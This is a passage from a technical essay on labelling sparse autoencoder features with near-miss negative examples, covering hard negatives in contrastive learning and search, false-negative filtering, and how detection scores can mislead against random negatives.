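An explainer's weights don't change when it reads near-misses, so it cannot collapse in this way. But if it sees only a few, one strange example may still have too much influence on the label. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes a remedy from search engine research that also suits labels. The method, *SimANS*, picks negatives of moderate similarity, which rank near the correct answers but aren't the hardest available.

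### Negatives that are really positives

A more common danger is that the examples chosen as the hardest negatives are actually positives. Robinson and colleagues give two principles for choosing negatives: a negative should belong to a different class from the anchor, and the network should currently embed it close to the anchor. Without class labels these principles conflict, because the examples most similar to the anchor are also the most likely to share its class.

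Debiased contrastive learning, which Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects statistically for positives that are sampled as negatives. Let τ⁺ be the probability that a random item belongs to the anchor's class, and let τ⁻ = 1 − τ⁺. With ten equally common classes, τ⁺ is 0.1, so one in ten random "negatives" is really a positive. The sampling distribution is the mixture q = τ⁻q⁻ + τ⁺q⁺, where q⁻ is the distribution of true negatives and q⁺ is the distribution of hidden positives. Rearranging gives q⁻ = (q − τ⁺q⁺)/τ⁻, so researchers can subtract the positives' contribution if they can estimate q⁺.

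Robinson and colleagues combined this correction with their similarity weighting. They estimated q⁺ from altered copies of the anchor, such as cropped images. This removed only some of the hidden positives, and raising β did not always improve the results. When they used class labels to supply true positives, accuracy kept rising with β until it levelled off. This suggests that much of the harm from hard negatives came from false negatives among them.

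Search engines provide the clearest measurements. A training set for search pairs each question with a passage that answers it and treats other passages as negatives. The widely used MS MARCO set has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 marked answers per question. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) manually checked the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were correct answers or highly relevant. For the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the second-ranked unmarked passage explained that kilo means a thousand and mega means a million.

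Training on these passages hurt performance badly. Qu and colleagues measured performance by the rank of the first correct passage, on a scale where 100 means that it always comes first. Their system scored 33.3 when trained without hard negatives and 26.0 when trained with unfiltered ones. When they used a slower, more accurate network to discard likely positives from the hard negatives, the score rose to 36.4.

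In *Condenser* (2021), by contrast, unfiltered hard negatives improved the system, possibly because a better search had found better ones. Filtering also took thousands of times as much computation as finding the negatives. False negatives therefore don't always ruin training, but they remain common. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one language model to look for them and a stronger one to check the results, and found at least one in more than half of the MS MARCO training questions.

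They also compared ways of handling false negatives. With one search model, average performance across 16 tests was 0.504 on the original data, 0.502 after they removed the false negatives, and 0.518 after they relabelled them as correct answers. The gain is small, but it supports keeping these texts as positives. Recent reviews describe a wider move towards filtering with language models. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) lists this among current methods, and *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites work in which a language model's judgments removed false negatives more effectively than a similarity-score cut-off.

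### What "inactive" means for a feature

Feature labelling avoids most of this trouble because researchers can run the network to find any hidden positives. If the feature fires on a candidate, they add the text to the activating examples, much as Thakur and colleagues relabelled their false negatives. Robinson and colleagues could only approximate their formula's restriction to true negatives, but here researchers can check it directly. They can therefore search much closer to the activating examples than search engine developers can without filtering. The result of the check still depends on several choices.

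An activation threshold may separate two texts that express the same idea. Qu and colleagues faced a similar problem with their filter, which scored passages from 0 to 1. They accepted passages below 0.1 as negatives and those above 0.9 as positives, and left out the rest. This kind of gap would give an explainer cleaner examples of a feature, but it would also remove the texts closest to the boundary. Researchers who use a gap should record it with the label, so that readers know which activations the label doesn't cover.

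Researchers also have to choose how much text to run through the model and how much to show the explainer. A language model's response to a word depends on what came before it, so an excerpt may activate a feature in its original document but not when run alone. Paulo and colleagues found that the length of the examples shown to the explainer had no significant effect on label scores. This suggests that length matters little for typical features, but an average can obscure the few that depend on much earlier text. A near-miss is safest when the feature stays inactive in the full passage and the excerpt shown to the explainer includes the relevant context.

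Near-misses also depend on whether activation is measured per token or per text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes examples built around one target token and up to 32 tokens before it. If activation is recorded only at the target token, the feature may be inactive there but active a few words earlier, and an explainer that treats the whole excerpt as inactive would draw the wrong conclusion. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses features that have a single activation for a whole 128-token text, and it instructs the explainer to describe what the texts share rather than look for a trigger token. A one-word edit is less likely to produce a near-miss for such a feature, so changing the topic or intent of the whole text would be a better place to start.

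Other features can also affect whether a feature counts as active. Some SAEs keep only the k largest activations. Suppose k is 32 and the feature's value on some token is 2.0. If 40 other features have higher values, the SAE sets this one to zero. On another token, where only 20 have higher values, the SAE keeps the same 2.0. The first text looks like a near-miss even though the feature's own response was just as strong. Feature absorption can have a similar effect, because a more specific feature fires in place of the expected one. Comparing the values before the SAE discards any, and noting which other features fired, can help explain such cases.

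### How sharp is the edge?

Near-misses are most useful if the texts on either side of the firing boundary differ in a way readers can recognise. Paulo and Belrose provide some evidence on whether readers can do this. They looked at five 32-token excerpts at a time, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the one that did not. Across 105 features from a small language model, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the four activating excerpts came from the strongest activations.

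This shows that many features have a recognisable core, but not that they have a clear boundary. Paulo and Belrose used inactive texts that had activated other features, and did not select them for similarity to the activating texts. Texts that activate a units-of-measurement feature are much easier to distinguish from a passage about a dog than from a passage about prices.

In a second experiment, Paulo and Belrose tested whether the language model Llama 3.1 70B could detect differences in activation strength, using only texts that activated each feature. They divided these texts into ten levels, from weakest to strongest, then gave the model four texts from one level and one from another and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the levels were close together, the model did little better than chance. Its best accuracy was 51%, with four texts from the strongest level and one from the weakest.

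When one strong text appeared among four weak ones instead, accuracy fell to about 13%, worse than guessing. Perhaps the weak texts varied so much that one of them often looked more out of place than the strong text did. Many features seem to have a clear centre and to become less coherent as the activation weakens. The results don't fit the idea that most features are simple switches for a single concept, because then weakly and strongly activating texts would look alike.

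For such a feature, two texts on either side of the threshold may not differ in any way that a short label can express, and an explainer asked to account for the difference may invent one. A better approach is to contrast strongly activating texts with clearly inactive near-misses, and to state that the label describes only strong activations. For the most interpretable features in the study, however, evaluators still picked out the inactive text more than 75% of the time when the other texts were weakly activating. Near-misses close to the threshold are more likely to be worth the effort for these features. Researchers could test this by repeating the first experiment with weakly activating texts and a retrieved near-miss as the odd one out.

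## Writing the label with near-misses in view

After finding near-misses, researchers still have to get the explainer to use them. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only activating texts. They instructed it to describe concisely the patterns common to the examples, without listing several possible interpretations. For the "don't stop" neuron, "the word stop" satisfies those instructions. A contrastive prompt adds inactive texts and instructs the explainer to describe what separates the two groups.

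### Two groups of examples in one prompt

The documentation for EleutherAI's Delphi library, *Automated Interpretability*, describes ContrastiveExplainer, which builds such a prompt by putting activating and inactive texts together, so that the explainer is less likely to pick a label that fits both. The library switches to ContrastiveExplainer automatically when a user asks for near-misses from the FAISS similarity search. The documented example allows up to 15 activating texts and 5 inactive ones. It also sets a threshold of 0.3, which the documentation doesn't define.

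For the "don't stop" neuron, a search by meaning might fill all five places for inactive examples with texts like "I couldn't quit", which wouldn't rule out the label "the word stop". With only five places, choosing near-misses that rule out different labels makes more sense than taking the five closest. The four foils for the deception label, for instance, would need four of those places.

The documentation doesn't compare labels written with and without the inactive texts. For that comparison, the evidence comes from image models.

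### Subtracting what the near-misses share

FALCON, an earlier method for image features, used near-misses without using a language model to compare anything. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) collect the images that strongly activate a feature and crop each one to the region responsible. They match each crop with five captions from a large collection and score the words in those captions. A word's score for one image is the similarity between the image and the best-matching caption that contains the word, or zero if none of the five does. The word's final score is its average over the images.

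They then look for near-misses. Let hᵢ be an image's activation on the feature, h₋ᵢ the list of its activations on all the other features, and μ the average of h₋ᵢ over the strongly activating images. An image qualifies if

hᵢ < ε and h₋ᵢ · μ ≥ β,

where ε is the feature's average activation and β is 0.7. Such an image resembles the activating ones in everything the network represents except the feature under study. Delphi's search relies on a separate embedding model for this judgment, while FALCON uses the network itself. Finally, Kalibhat and colleagues extract words from the near-misses and delete those words from the label.

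One feature fires on Komondors, large dogs with corded white coats. The two highest-scoring words for its activating images were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). Both also turned up in the near-misses, so they were the least useful for marking the feature's boundary. The method deleted them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

Human raters judged whether FALCON's words were relevant to the images, and the top five words had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84. These results are encouraging, but the test doesn't check the feature's boundary, because "white" and "dog" are also relevant to a picture of a Komondor.

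Deleting words also goes wrong when a feature depends on a combination. Suppose a feature fires on white dogs but not on white cats or brown dogs. Deleting every word that also describes a near-miss would remove both "white" and "dog", although the right label is "white dog". A language model that looks at the same images can keep both words and join them. FALCON can also explain only roughly 20% of a network's features, because it needs more than ten strongly activating images for each one. *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of labelling methods, could apply it only to layers 2 to 4 of the image network ResNet18.

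### Five choices of negative

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of negative example for labelling SAE features of vision models. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels and was given activating images either alone or with one kind of negative. The images were computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck cancer tissue, and satellite images.

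The simplest negatives were random images with low activations. To get near-misses, Meissen and colleagues started from an activating image with representation z and activation a(z), and moved it along the feature's direction v to a lower target activation a*:

z* = z + (a* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖².

The activation is v · z plus a constant, so the added term changes it from a(z) to a*. The part of z at right angles to v stays the same. In effect, z* represents the original image with only the concept changed.

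No real image has this representation, so they tried to approximate it in two ways. They retrieved the nearest real image, measuring distance either between the embeddings or across the activations of all the features. They also trained an image generator to turn representations back into pictures, and used it to produce counterfactuals in pairs, one with the activation pushed up and one with it pushed down.

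GPT-4.1 then used each label to sort up to 100 activating and 100 inactive images that the explainer had not seen. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in per cent. Guessing would score 50. For the faces, Meissen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL, as the explainer.

| Negatives shown to the explainer | Faces (GPT-4.1) | Faces (Qwen3-VL) | Tissue (GPT-4.1) | Satellite (GPT-4.1) |
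|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactual | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

On face images, counterfactuals gave the best labels with GPT-4.1, but random negatives did better than counterfactuals with Qwen3-VL. On tissue and satellite images, random negatives gave the best labels, and counterfactuals did worse than no negatives. Retrieved neighbours did worse than random negatives in every case. They also did worse than no negatives with GPT-4.1, but they improved Qwen3-VL's labels, which were close to chance without negatives.

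Some of these differences are too small to rely on. Meissen and colleagues calculate that a difference must exceed 0.6 points on faces, 0.9 on tissue and 0.5 on satellite images to be statistically significant. On tissue, random negatives and no negatives differ by only 0.6 points, which is below the threshold. The calculation covers only chance in picking the test images, and it assumes five scoring runs per method. With one run each, the same formula raises the threshold for faces to about 1.3 points, which is as large as the counterfactuals' lead over random negatives. The neighbours' deficit of 4 to 8 points against random negatives is much harder to attribute to chance.

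A smaller experiment used 14 facial attributes with known names, such as glasses and beards. Labels written with random negatives scored 85.2, those written with counterfactuals 87.5, and the true names 88.2. Using random negatives, the explainer mislabelled the attribute "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", presumably because many of the inactive faces wore hats. A counterfactual that changed only the hair colour would have ruled out that label.

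Neither counterfactuals nor random negatives gave the best label for every face feature. Keeping the higher-scoring label for each feature raised the average score to 72.1, from 67.2 with counterfactuals alone and 65.9 with random negatives alone. Part of this gain is artificial, because picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even when the labels are equally good. Scoring the chosen labels again on new images would correct for this.

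### Why the retrieved neighbours did badly

Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images differing only in the desired concept are rare, but rarity alone doesn't account for the results. If it did, generated counterfactuals should solve the problem, since nobody has to find them. They did on faces, but on tissue they scored even lower than the neighbours. Meissen and colleagues explain this separately, saying that one can take the glasses off a face, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water would look like without the water. This explanation is plausible, and the same difficulty probably hurt the neighbours too, because the search for them started from the same imaginary image.

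Some of the neighbours may not have been near-misses. The retrieval formula searches the whole image collection, and the paper's description of it includes no check that the feature is inactive on the retrieved image. The search also aimed close to the boundary. If the activating images came from the top tenth of activations, for example, the target a* was the 95th percentile of the inactive ones. A real image near that target could easily activate the feature. The prompt would then wrongly describe the image as lacking the pattern, and the explainer would have to come up with some other difference. Unfiltered hard negatives similarly harmed the search engine that Qu and colleagues trained. Running each retrieved image through the network would show whether it activates the feature, and would take little compute.

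The same doubt applies to the generated images. When Meissen and colleagues turned face representations into pictures and encoded the pictures again, the new representations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.746 to the originals. A picture meant to leave the feature inactive may therefore still activate it.

The wording of the prompts may also have favoured random negatives. The prompts instruct the explainer to look for the main concept and avoid "minor details", and one instructs it to find "the most noticeable change between the two images". This is good advice for random negatives, but when the negative is a near-miss, the right answer may be a minor detail and the most noticeable change may be the background.

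The scoring set contained activating and inactive images, none chosen specifically as near-misses. Suppose a satellite feature fires on open water and every near-miss shows a marsh. The explainer might write "no vegetation", which correctly separates each pair but also fits car parks and deserts. The label "someone knows about a fault" has the same error, since it left out the lie because both sentences contained one. On an ordinary test, this kind of omission lowers the score a lot, while a sharper boundary raises it only a little because few random images lie near the boundary.

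With neighbours as negatives, more of the labels were apparently wrong, rather than narrower and more exact in a way the test was unsuited to measure. The published precision and recall figures appear to be averages over the active and inactive classes, since F1 is often lower than both, which cannot happen when all three describe one class. On such averages, a label that is merely too narrow has much higher precision than recall. One failed face label, "Old Wooden Interior Background", scored 76% precision and 55% recall, about what a label would get by matching a tenth of the active images and none of the inactive ones. With neighbours chosen by feature activations, GPT-4.1's face labels averaged 63.1% precision and 60.7% recall. That gap of 2.4 points is almost the same as the 2.3 points without negatives (66.3% and 64.0%), whereas narrower labels would have widened it.

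Meissen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong label can also score well if it overlaps heavily with the right one. Let φ be the F1 score that a feature would get against the concept it really follows, and let c be the share of that concept and of a wrong label that falls under both. The wrong label then scores about c × φ. Suppose a feature follows beards with φ = 0.95, and in a collection of faces, 90% of the bearded faces are older men and 90% of the older men have beards. The label "older men" then scores about 0.855. Young men with beards and older men without them would expose the error, but a random sample contains few of either.

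Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, put near-misses in the test. Each test pair had two images with very similar overall representations, one of which activated the feature at less than 15% of the other's strength. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the image that activated the feature more, using a set of example images as the explanation instead of a label. When Gu and colleagues added images with the lowest activations to those with the highest, accuracy rose in all eight combinations of dataset and vision model, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. On one collection of bird photographs, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0%. They had not selected the low-activation images for similarity, so ordinary negatives can help a model find the feature's boundary even when the test is hard.

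They also tried images reconstructed with the feature turned up and down, which are similar to counterfactuals. Adding these to the most activating images changed accuracy by between −3.3 and +2.8 points. In a smaller test with written labels, accuracy was 62.9% when the explainer received only the most activating images and 64.7% when it also received the reconstructions.

Neither study combined checked, real near-misses in the prompt with near-misses in the test. On present evidence, a prompt should probably include both random negatives and near-misses. The random negatives give the explainer a reason to mention the general subject, such as open water, and the near-misses can then refine the label.

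### Strong and weak activating examples

Weakly activating examples are close to the firing boundary, as near-misses are, but the feature still fires on them. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues measured how much these weak examples matter by comparing labels written from the most activating texts with labels written from texts across the whole activation range.

The clearest case is a feature in Gemma 2 9b that responds to the word "buffer". The explainer's label from the top examples described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Its label from the whole range of examples also covered zones, cushions, "buff" and "Buffy". This wider label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. It also scored higher on fuzzing (0.95 against 0.80), a test in which the scorer judges whether the marked words in a text are the activating ones.

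The wider sample included "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, but also the phrase "cushion the blow". The feature seems to respond to spelling in some texts and to meaning in others. Even the better label doesn't show the limits of either pattern, and the explainer had no inactive texts from which to infer them. Testing "bluff" for spelling and "barrier" and "shield" for meaning would be a good start.

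Another feature, by contrast, got a worse label when the explainer saw examples from the whole range instead of only the top ones. The label from the top examples was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 on detection. The label from the whole range said that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles" and similar words, and it scored 0.54, barely better than a label taken at random. Nearly every English text contains a preposition, so including even one text where the feature was inactive could have shown the explainer that this label was too broad.

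Across more than 500 features, the choice of sample mattered much less than these two cases suggest. The median detection score was 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with texts from the whole range. Labels from top examples were better at rejecting inactive texts but missed more of the weakly activating ones.

Meissen and colleagues found that the best range of activations to draw examples from depends on the images. On faces, labels were best when the activating examples came from the top fifth. On tissue and satellite images, it was better to include roughly the top half, and using only the most extreme images lowered scores by about six points. For example, they note that a feature for pale, weakly stained tissue may activate most strongly on an empty slide, so an explainer given only the strongest examples would describe the wrong thing. The mixture of strong and weak examples in *Massive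 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is a reasonable compromise when the kind of feature isn't known in advance.

### Learning from labels that fail

Some methods go beyond a single prompt, among them the tree-based explainer of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi and agents that test their own labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train the explainer itself, using the network's activations as feedback. Their explainer reads no example texts when it writes a label. It receives the feature's decoder direction v, which they add to the model's internal state h at a placeholder word, scaled to the same length:

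h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v.

The explainer first learns to imitate existing labels from the Neuronpedia database. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate, and He and colleagues run the texts through the network. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label, and the rejected label is usually the best of the candidates that score at least 15% lower. Training then makes the preferred label more likely relative to the rejected one, and the whole procedure runs twice. He and colleagues call the rejected labels hard negatives because they sound plausible and may nearly work, but they are labels, not inputs like near-misses.

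The training made texts written from the labels much more likely to activate the feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9b, 46% of the texts written from the new labels reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and about 40% for labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, this feedback doesn't penalize a label for leaving out activating texts, because the test only uses texts that fit the label. For the "buffer" feature, the label "buffer zones between countries" could earn a high score even though it omits "buffet", which also activates the feature. He and colleagues observed something like this when they raised the number of candidates from two to ten. More of the generated texts activated the feature, but the labels became worse at describing its effect on the model's output. They think that aiming for high activations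 narrows the labels.

One of their own labels, for a Llama feature, may be too narrow. The trained explainer wrote that the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles reached an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value on record. GPT-5 had labelled the same feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", and a text written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. The trained explainer's label is clearly closer, but these results don't show whether the film titles matter. The sentence "My sister hates Mondays" would be a good test. If it activates the feature, the label is too narrow; otherwise, the sentence is a near-miss that justifies mentioning films.

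He et al. also report a large gap between texts meant to activate a feature and texts meant to leave it inactive, and they treat the gap as evidence of sharp boundaries. But they told the model writing the inactive texts to make them "completely unrelated" to the label. The label "deception" would pass such a test against pancake recipes even if the feature also activated on texts that only resemble deception.

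Their human evaluation is more convincing. Three people each saw labels for 50 features and, for each feature, picked which of two similar texts activated it; the other text had zero activation. On average, they picked correctly for 43.67 features with the trained explainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's. Guessing would give 25. The sample is small and the lead over Claude is only three features, but the result suggests that an explainer can learn to draw better boundaries without seeing near-misses when it writes a label. None of the labels came from a contrastive prompt, so the evaluation can't show whether training or contrastive prompting works better.

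The two approaches could also be combined. A text that fits a candidate label but doesn't activate the feature is often a near-miss, but SAEExplainer keeps only its activation value. Giving the explainer the text as well could help it identify why the label failed.

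## Scoring a label against near-misses

Even a label written using near-misses needs to be tested on texts the explainer didn't see. The usual test is detection. If the inactive texts in that test are chosen at random, a label that gets the subject roughly right can score almost as well as one that gets the boundary right.

### How detection works

Paulo and colleagues give the scorer a label, a few worked examples and five shuffled excerpts, and the scorer outputs 1 or 0 for each excerpt. They use 100 activating and 100 inactive excerpts per feature, so scoring one label takes 40 prompts. Ten of the activating excerpts come from each tenth of the activation range, which makes weak activations count as much as strong ones.

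An earlier version of the test, which EleutherAI described in 2024, used 50 activating texts and 20 random inactive ones. A scorer that answered yes every time would have been right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, without reading the label. To correct for this, EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

TP and FN are the numbers of activating texts that the scorer accepts and rejects. TN and FP are the numbers of inactive texts that it rejects and accepts. Balanced accuracy is therefore the average of the share of activating texts accepted and the share of inactive texts rejected. A scorer that always answers yes gets ½(1 + 0), or 50%, the same as guessing. When the two groups are the same size, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

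If the scorer applies the label correctly, the share of activating texts it accepts is the label's recall. Balanced accuracy doesn't include precision, which is TP / (TP + FP) and depends on how common activating texts are. Half the texts in a test with equal groups activate the feature, while hardly any ordinary text does.

### Why "the word stop" passes

Suppose someone tests the neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't" on a million excerpts. In this invented example, the word "stop" appears in 5,000 excerpts, and the neuron fires in 300 of those and nowhere else. This base rate of 0.03% is realistic, since Paulo and colleagues found that most features were active in less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose also that the scorer applies the label "the word stop" without mistakes.

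| Inactive texts in the test | Activating texts accepted | Inactive texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Containing "stop" | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Only 4,700 of the 999,700 inactive excerpts contain "stop". A random sample of 100 has about a 62% chance of including none of them. In that case, the broad label and the correct one, "stop after don't or can't", both get a perfect score, so the result doesn't distinguish them. Paulo and colleagues make the same point about their own test. They say that random texts cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word rarely appears in them.

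Over the whole million, the label matches 5,000 excerpts, of which 300 activate the neuron, so its precision is 6%. In general, let π be the base rate, r the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, and f the share of inactive texts that it wrongly accepts. Then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

Because π is so small, precision depends almost entirely on f. Suppose a feature fires in 0.1% of texts and the scorer, given a label, accepts 90% of the activating texts and rejects 90% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but in a million texts it would accept 900 activating texts and 99,900 inactive ones, for a precision of 0.9%. For half of the accepted texts to be activating, f would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%.

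A test with 100 random negatives can't measure a rate that small. If the scorer rejects all 100, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows f to be as high as 3%. If f were 3% and the base rate were still 0.1%, a label with perfect recall would have a precision of about 3%.

A score against near-misses doesn't measure precision either. If "stop" appeared without activating the neuron in only ten of the million excerpts, the broad label would still score 50% against those ten, but its precision would be 300 out of 310, or 97%. To combine the two kinds of test, a researcher needs to know how common the near-misses are. If they make up a share w of all inactive texts, then

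f = w × f(near-misses) + (1 − w) × f(other inactive texts).

In the first example, w is 0.47% and the scorer wrongly accepts every near-miss but none of the other texts, so the formula recovers the 6% precision. The formula works only if the near-misses are a random sample from a group of known size, such as all inactive texts containing "stop", rather than the few closest results of a similarity search.

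It is often easier to measure precision directly, by collecting ordinary texts that match the label and running them through the network. In a random sample of 100 of the 5,000 "stop" excerpts, about six would activate the neuron. A keyword search finds the texts for this label, but for a label like "deception", a language model would first have to screen a large amount of text, and its mistakes would affect the estimate.

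### The neighbour test

The appendix to EleutherAI's 2024 post gave the first clear sign that real labels had this problem. When EleutherAI repeated the detection test with negatives taken from the ten most similar features, balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. It rose again when the negatives came from less similar features, as one would expect if the labels identified a general area but not a particular feature within it.

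EleutherAI concluded that the labels were not specific enough to distinguish between very similar contexts, but noted that some of the borrowed texts may have activated both features.

A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose a share c of the supposed negatives actually activate the feature, and the scorer treats them like any other activating text. It then accepts them at the rate r and the true negatives at the rate f, and the measured score works out as

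measured score − ½ = (1 − c) × (true score − ½).

A scorer that is right 80% of the time on both groups would score 72.5% if a quarter of the negatives were contaminated in this way, 65% if half were, and 50%, which is chance, only if all were. The scorer might accept the borrowed texts unusually often, but even if it accepted every contaminated one, three quarters of the negatives would have to be contaminated to lower its score to 50%. Co-occurrence on that scale seems unlikely, so the labels, the scorer or both probably had trouble with similar texts.

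Later work made close negatives a regular part of the method. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that existing labels are too broad and don't account for features that respond to several unrelated things. They test labels on inactive sentences chosen by similarity, and report that these sentences falsify labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They also write each label as a set of components and use a tree-based explainer to refine it over several rounds. Both changes improved label quality.

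Splitting a label into components also makes near-miss results easier to interpret. If the label for the "buffer" feature had separate components for spelling and meaning, wrongly accepting "bluff" would point to the spelling component, and wrongly accepting "barrier" would point to the meaning component. If one sentence covered both, the researcher would have to work out which part caused the error.

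### Scores with the overlapping texts removed

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the comparison with its "harder negatives", which exclude any text that activates the feature under test. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each wrote labels for the other to score.

The study's measure, AUROC, ranks texts by how strongly the scorer favours yes instead of counting its yes and no answers. Chance is again 0.5. A scorer that answers no to nearly everything has poor balanced accuracy, but it can still have a high AUROC if it puts the texts in the right order. For each of eight models, the table gives averages over 100 randomly chosen features in an ordinary SAE.

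| Model under study | Random negatives, Mistral scoring | Harder negatives, Mistral scoring | Random negatives, Qwen scoring | Harder negatives, Qwen scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
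| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Every score fell, and on average the harder negatives removed 30–40% of the labels' advantage over chance. The labels still did clearly better than guessing, unlike in the neighbour test. Removing the overlapping texts may partly explain this difference, but the two studies also used different models, SAEs and measures, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the overlap mattered in 2024.

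The harder negatives also change which model seems to have the best-labelled features. With random negatives and Mistral scoring, Gemma-2-9B is 0.080 ahead of GPT-2, but with harder negatives it is 0.002 behind. Apparently, Gemma's labels were better for identifying a text's general subject but no better for distinguishing similar texts.

Near-misses can also change the conclusion about a new kind of SAE. The study mainly proposes removing the most dominant direction from a model's internal activity before training the SAE on the rest. To test whether this made important features easier to label, the study scored the 100 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. The new SAEs did better against random negatives on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and all three Pythia models, whichever language model wrote the labels.

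Those five gains held up against harder negatives when Qwen wrote the labels, but two disappeared when Mistral wrote them. GPT-2's score rose from 0.665 to 0.715 with random negatives but fell from 0.629 to 0.619 with harder ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 0.586 to 0.699 with random negatives but fell from 0.625 to 0.621 with harder ones. The small declines are probably noise. Still, the study's main text reports the random-negative scores, which on their own make the improvement look more general than it is.

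### Where random negatives persist

Random negatives need no search and remain common. Neuronpedia uses a version of them in its fuzzing score, marking random words in the inactive texts in the same proportion as words are marked in the activating texts. A randomly marked word will hardly ever be "stop", so the label "the word stop" would pass this test as easily as it passes detection.

A high score may not show that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and some of the features got scores surprisingly close to those from a fully trained model. This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find features that fire on particular words, and these features are easy to label.

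Near-misses wouldn't expose this problem. If a feature in a random network fires on every "stop", then "the word stop" is the right label, and it will pass against any set of texts that don't activate the feature. Near-misses test whether a label fits its feature. A comparison with a random network is a better test of whether the feature reflects anything the model learned.

### Contrasting stories

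Some tests that use contrasting texts have little to do with near-misses. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to measure how interpretable an SAE is without asking a language model to judge it. They filtered more than 117 million Wikidata entries down to about 16,000 familiar subjects and drew 1,000 at random. GPT-4.1 then wrote five pairs of contrasting stories for each subject, 5,000 pairs in total.

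They run both stories of a pair through the model and average each feature's activation over all the words in a story. This gives two lists of averages, V₁ and V₂, with one entry per feature. They then take the differences

C = |V₁ − V₂|,

rescale them, and keep only the largest. The idea is that a good SAE should have at least one feature that responds to whatever distinguishes the stories. A second score measures how far V₁ + V₂ lies from its average over all pairs, again for the single most extreme feature, and so rewards features that respond to particular subjects. The final score is the sum of the two, minus a quarter of the SAE's sparsity measure.

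Gulko and colleagues compared 48 SAEs with this score. They checked its rankings against SAEBench, an established benchmark that does use a language model. The two agreed on which SAE was more interpretable in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. That figure is probably a little high, because they chose the weight of a quarter to give the best agreement. Without the sparsity term, agreement was 70.1%.

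The paper describes the stories in a pair as differing in only one targeted attribute, but the prompt asked GPT-4.1 for stories that diverge significantly in perspective, context or implication. For example, one story might present a lighthouse as a refuge for sailors, and the other might present it as a lonely prison for its keeper. The stories would share a subject but differ in mood, events and much of their vocabulary. If a feature fired on only one of them, any of these differences could be the reason, which is Winston's problem again.

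Even a pair of stories with only one difference wouldn't necessarily contain a near-miss, because a text is a near-miss for a particular feature, and someone has to check that the feature is inactive on it. The benchmark uses the same pairs for every feature and measures only the size of the difference in activation, so the feature with the largest difference may be active on both stories. It also uses no labels, so a high score means that some feature in the SAE responds differently to the two stories, but provides no evidence about whether that feature's label is right. Researchers could still use the pairs to make near-misses by finding features that are active on one story but not the other, then editing the stories until only one difference remains.

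### Bad label, weak scorer or contaminated negatives

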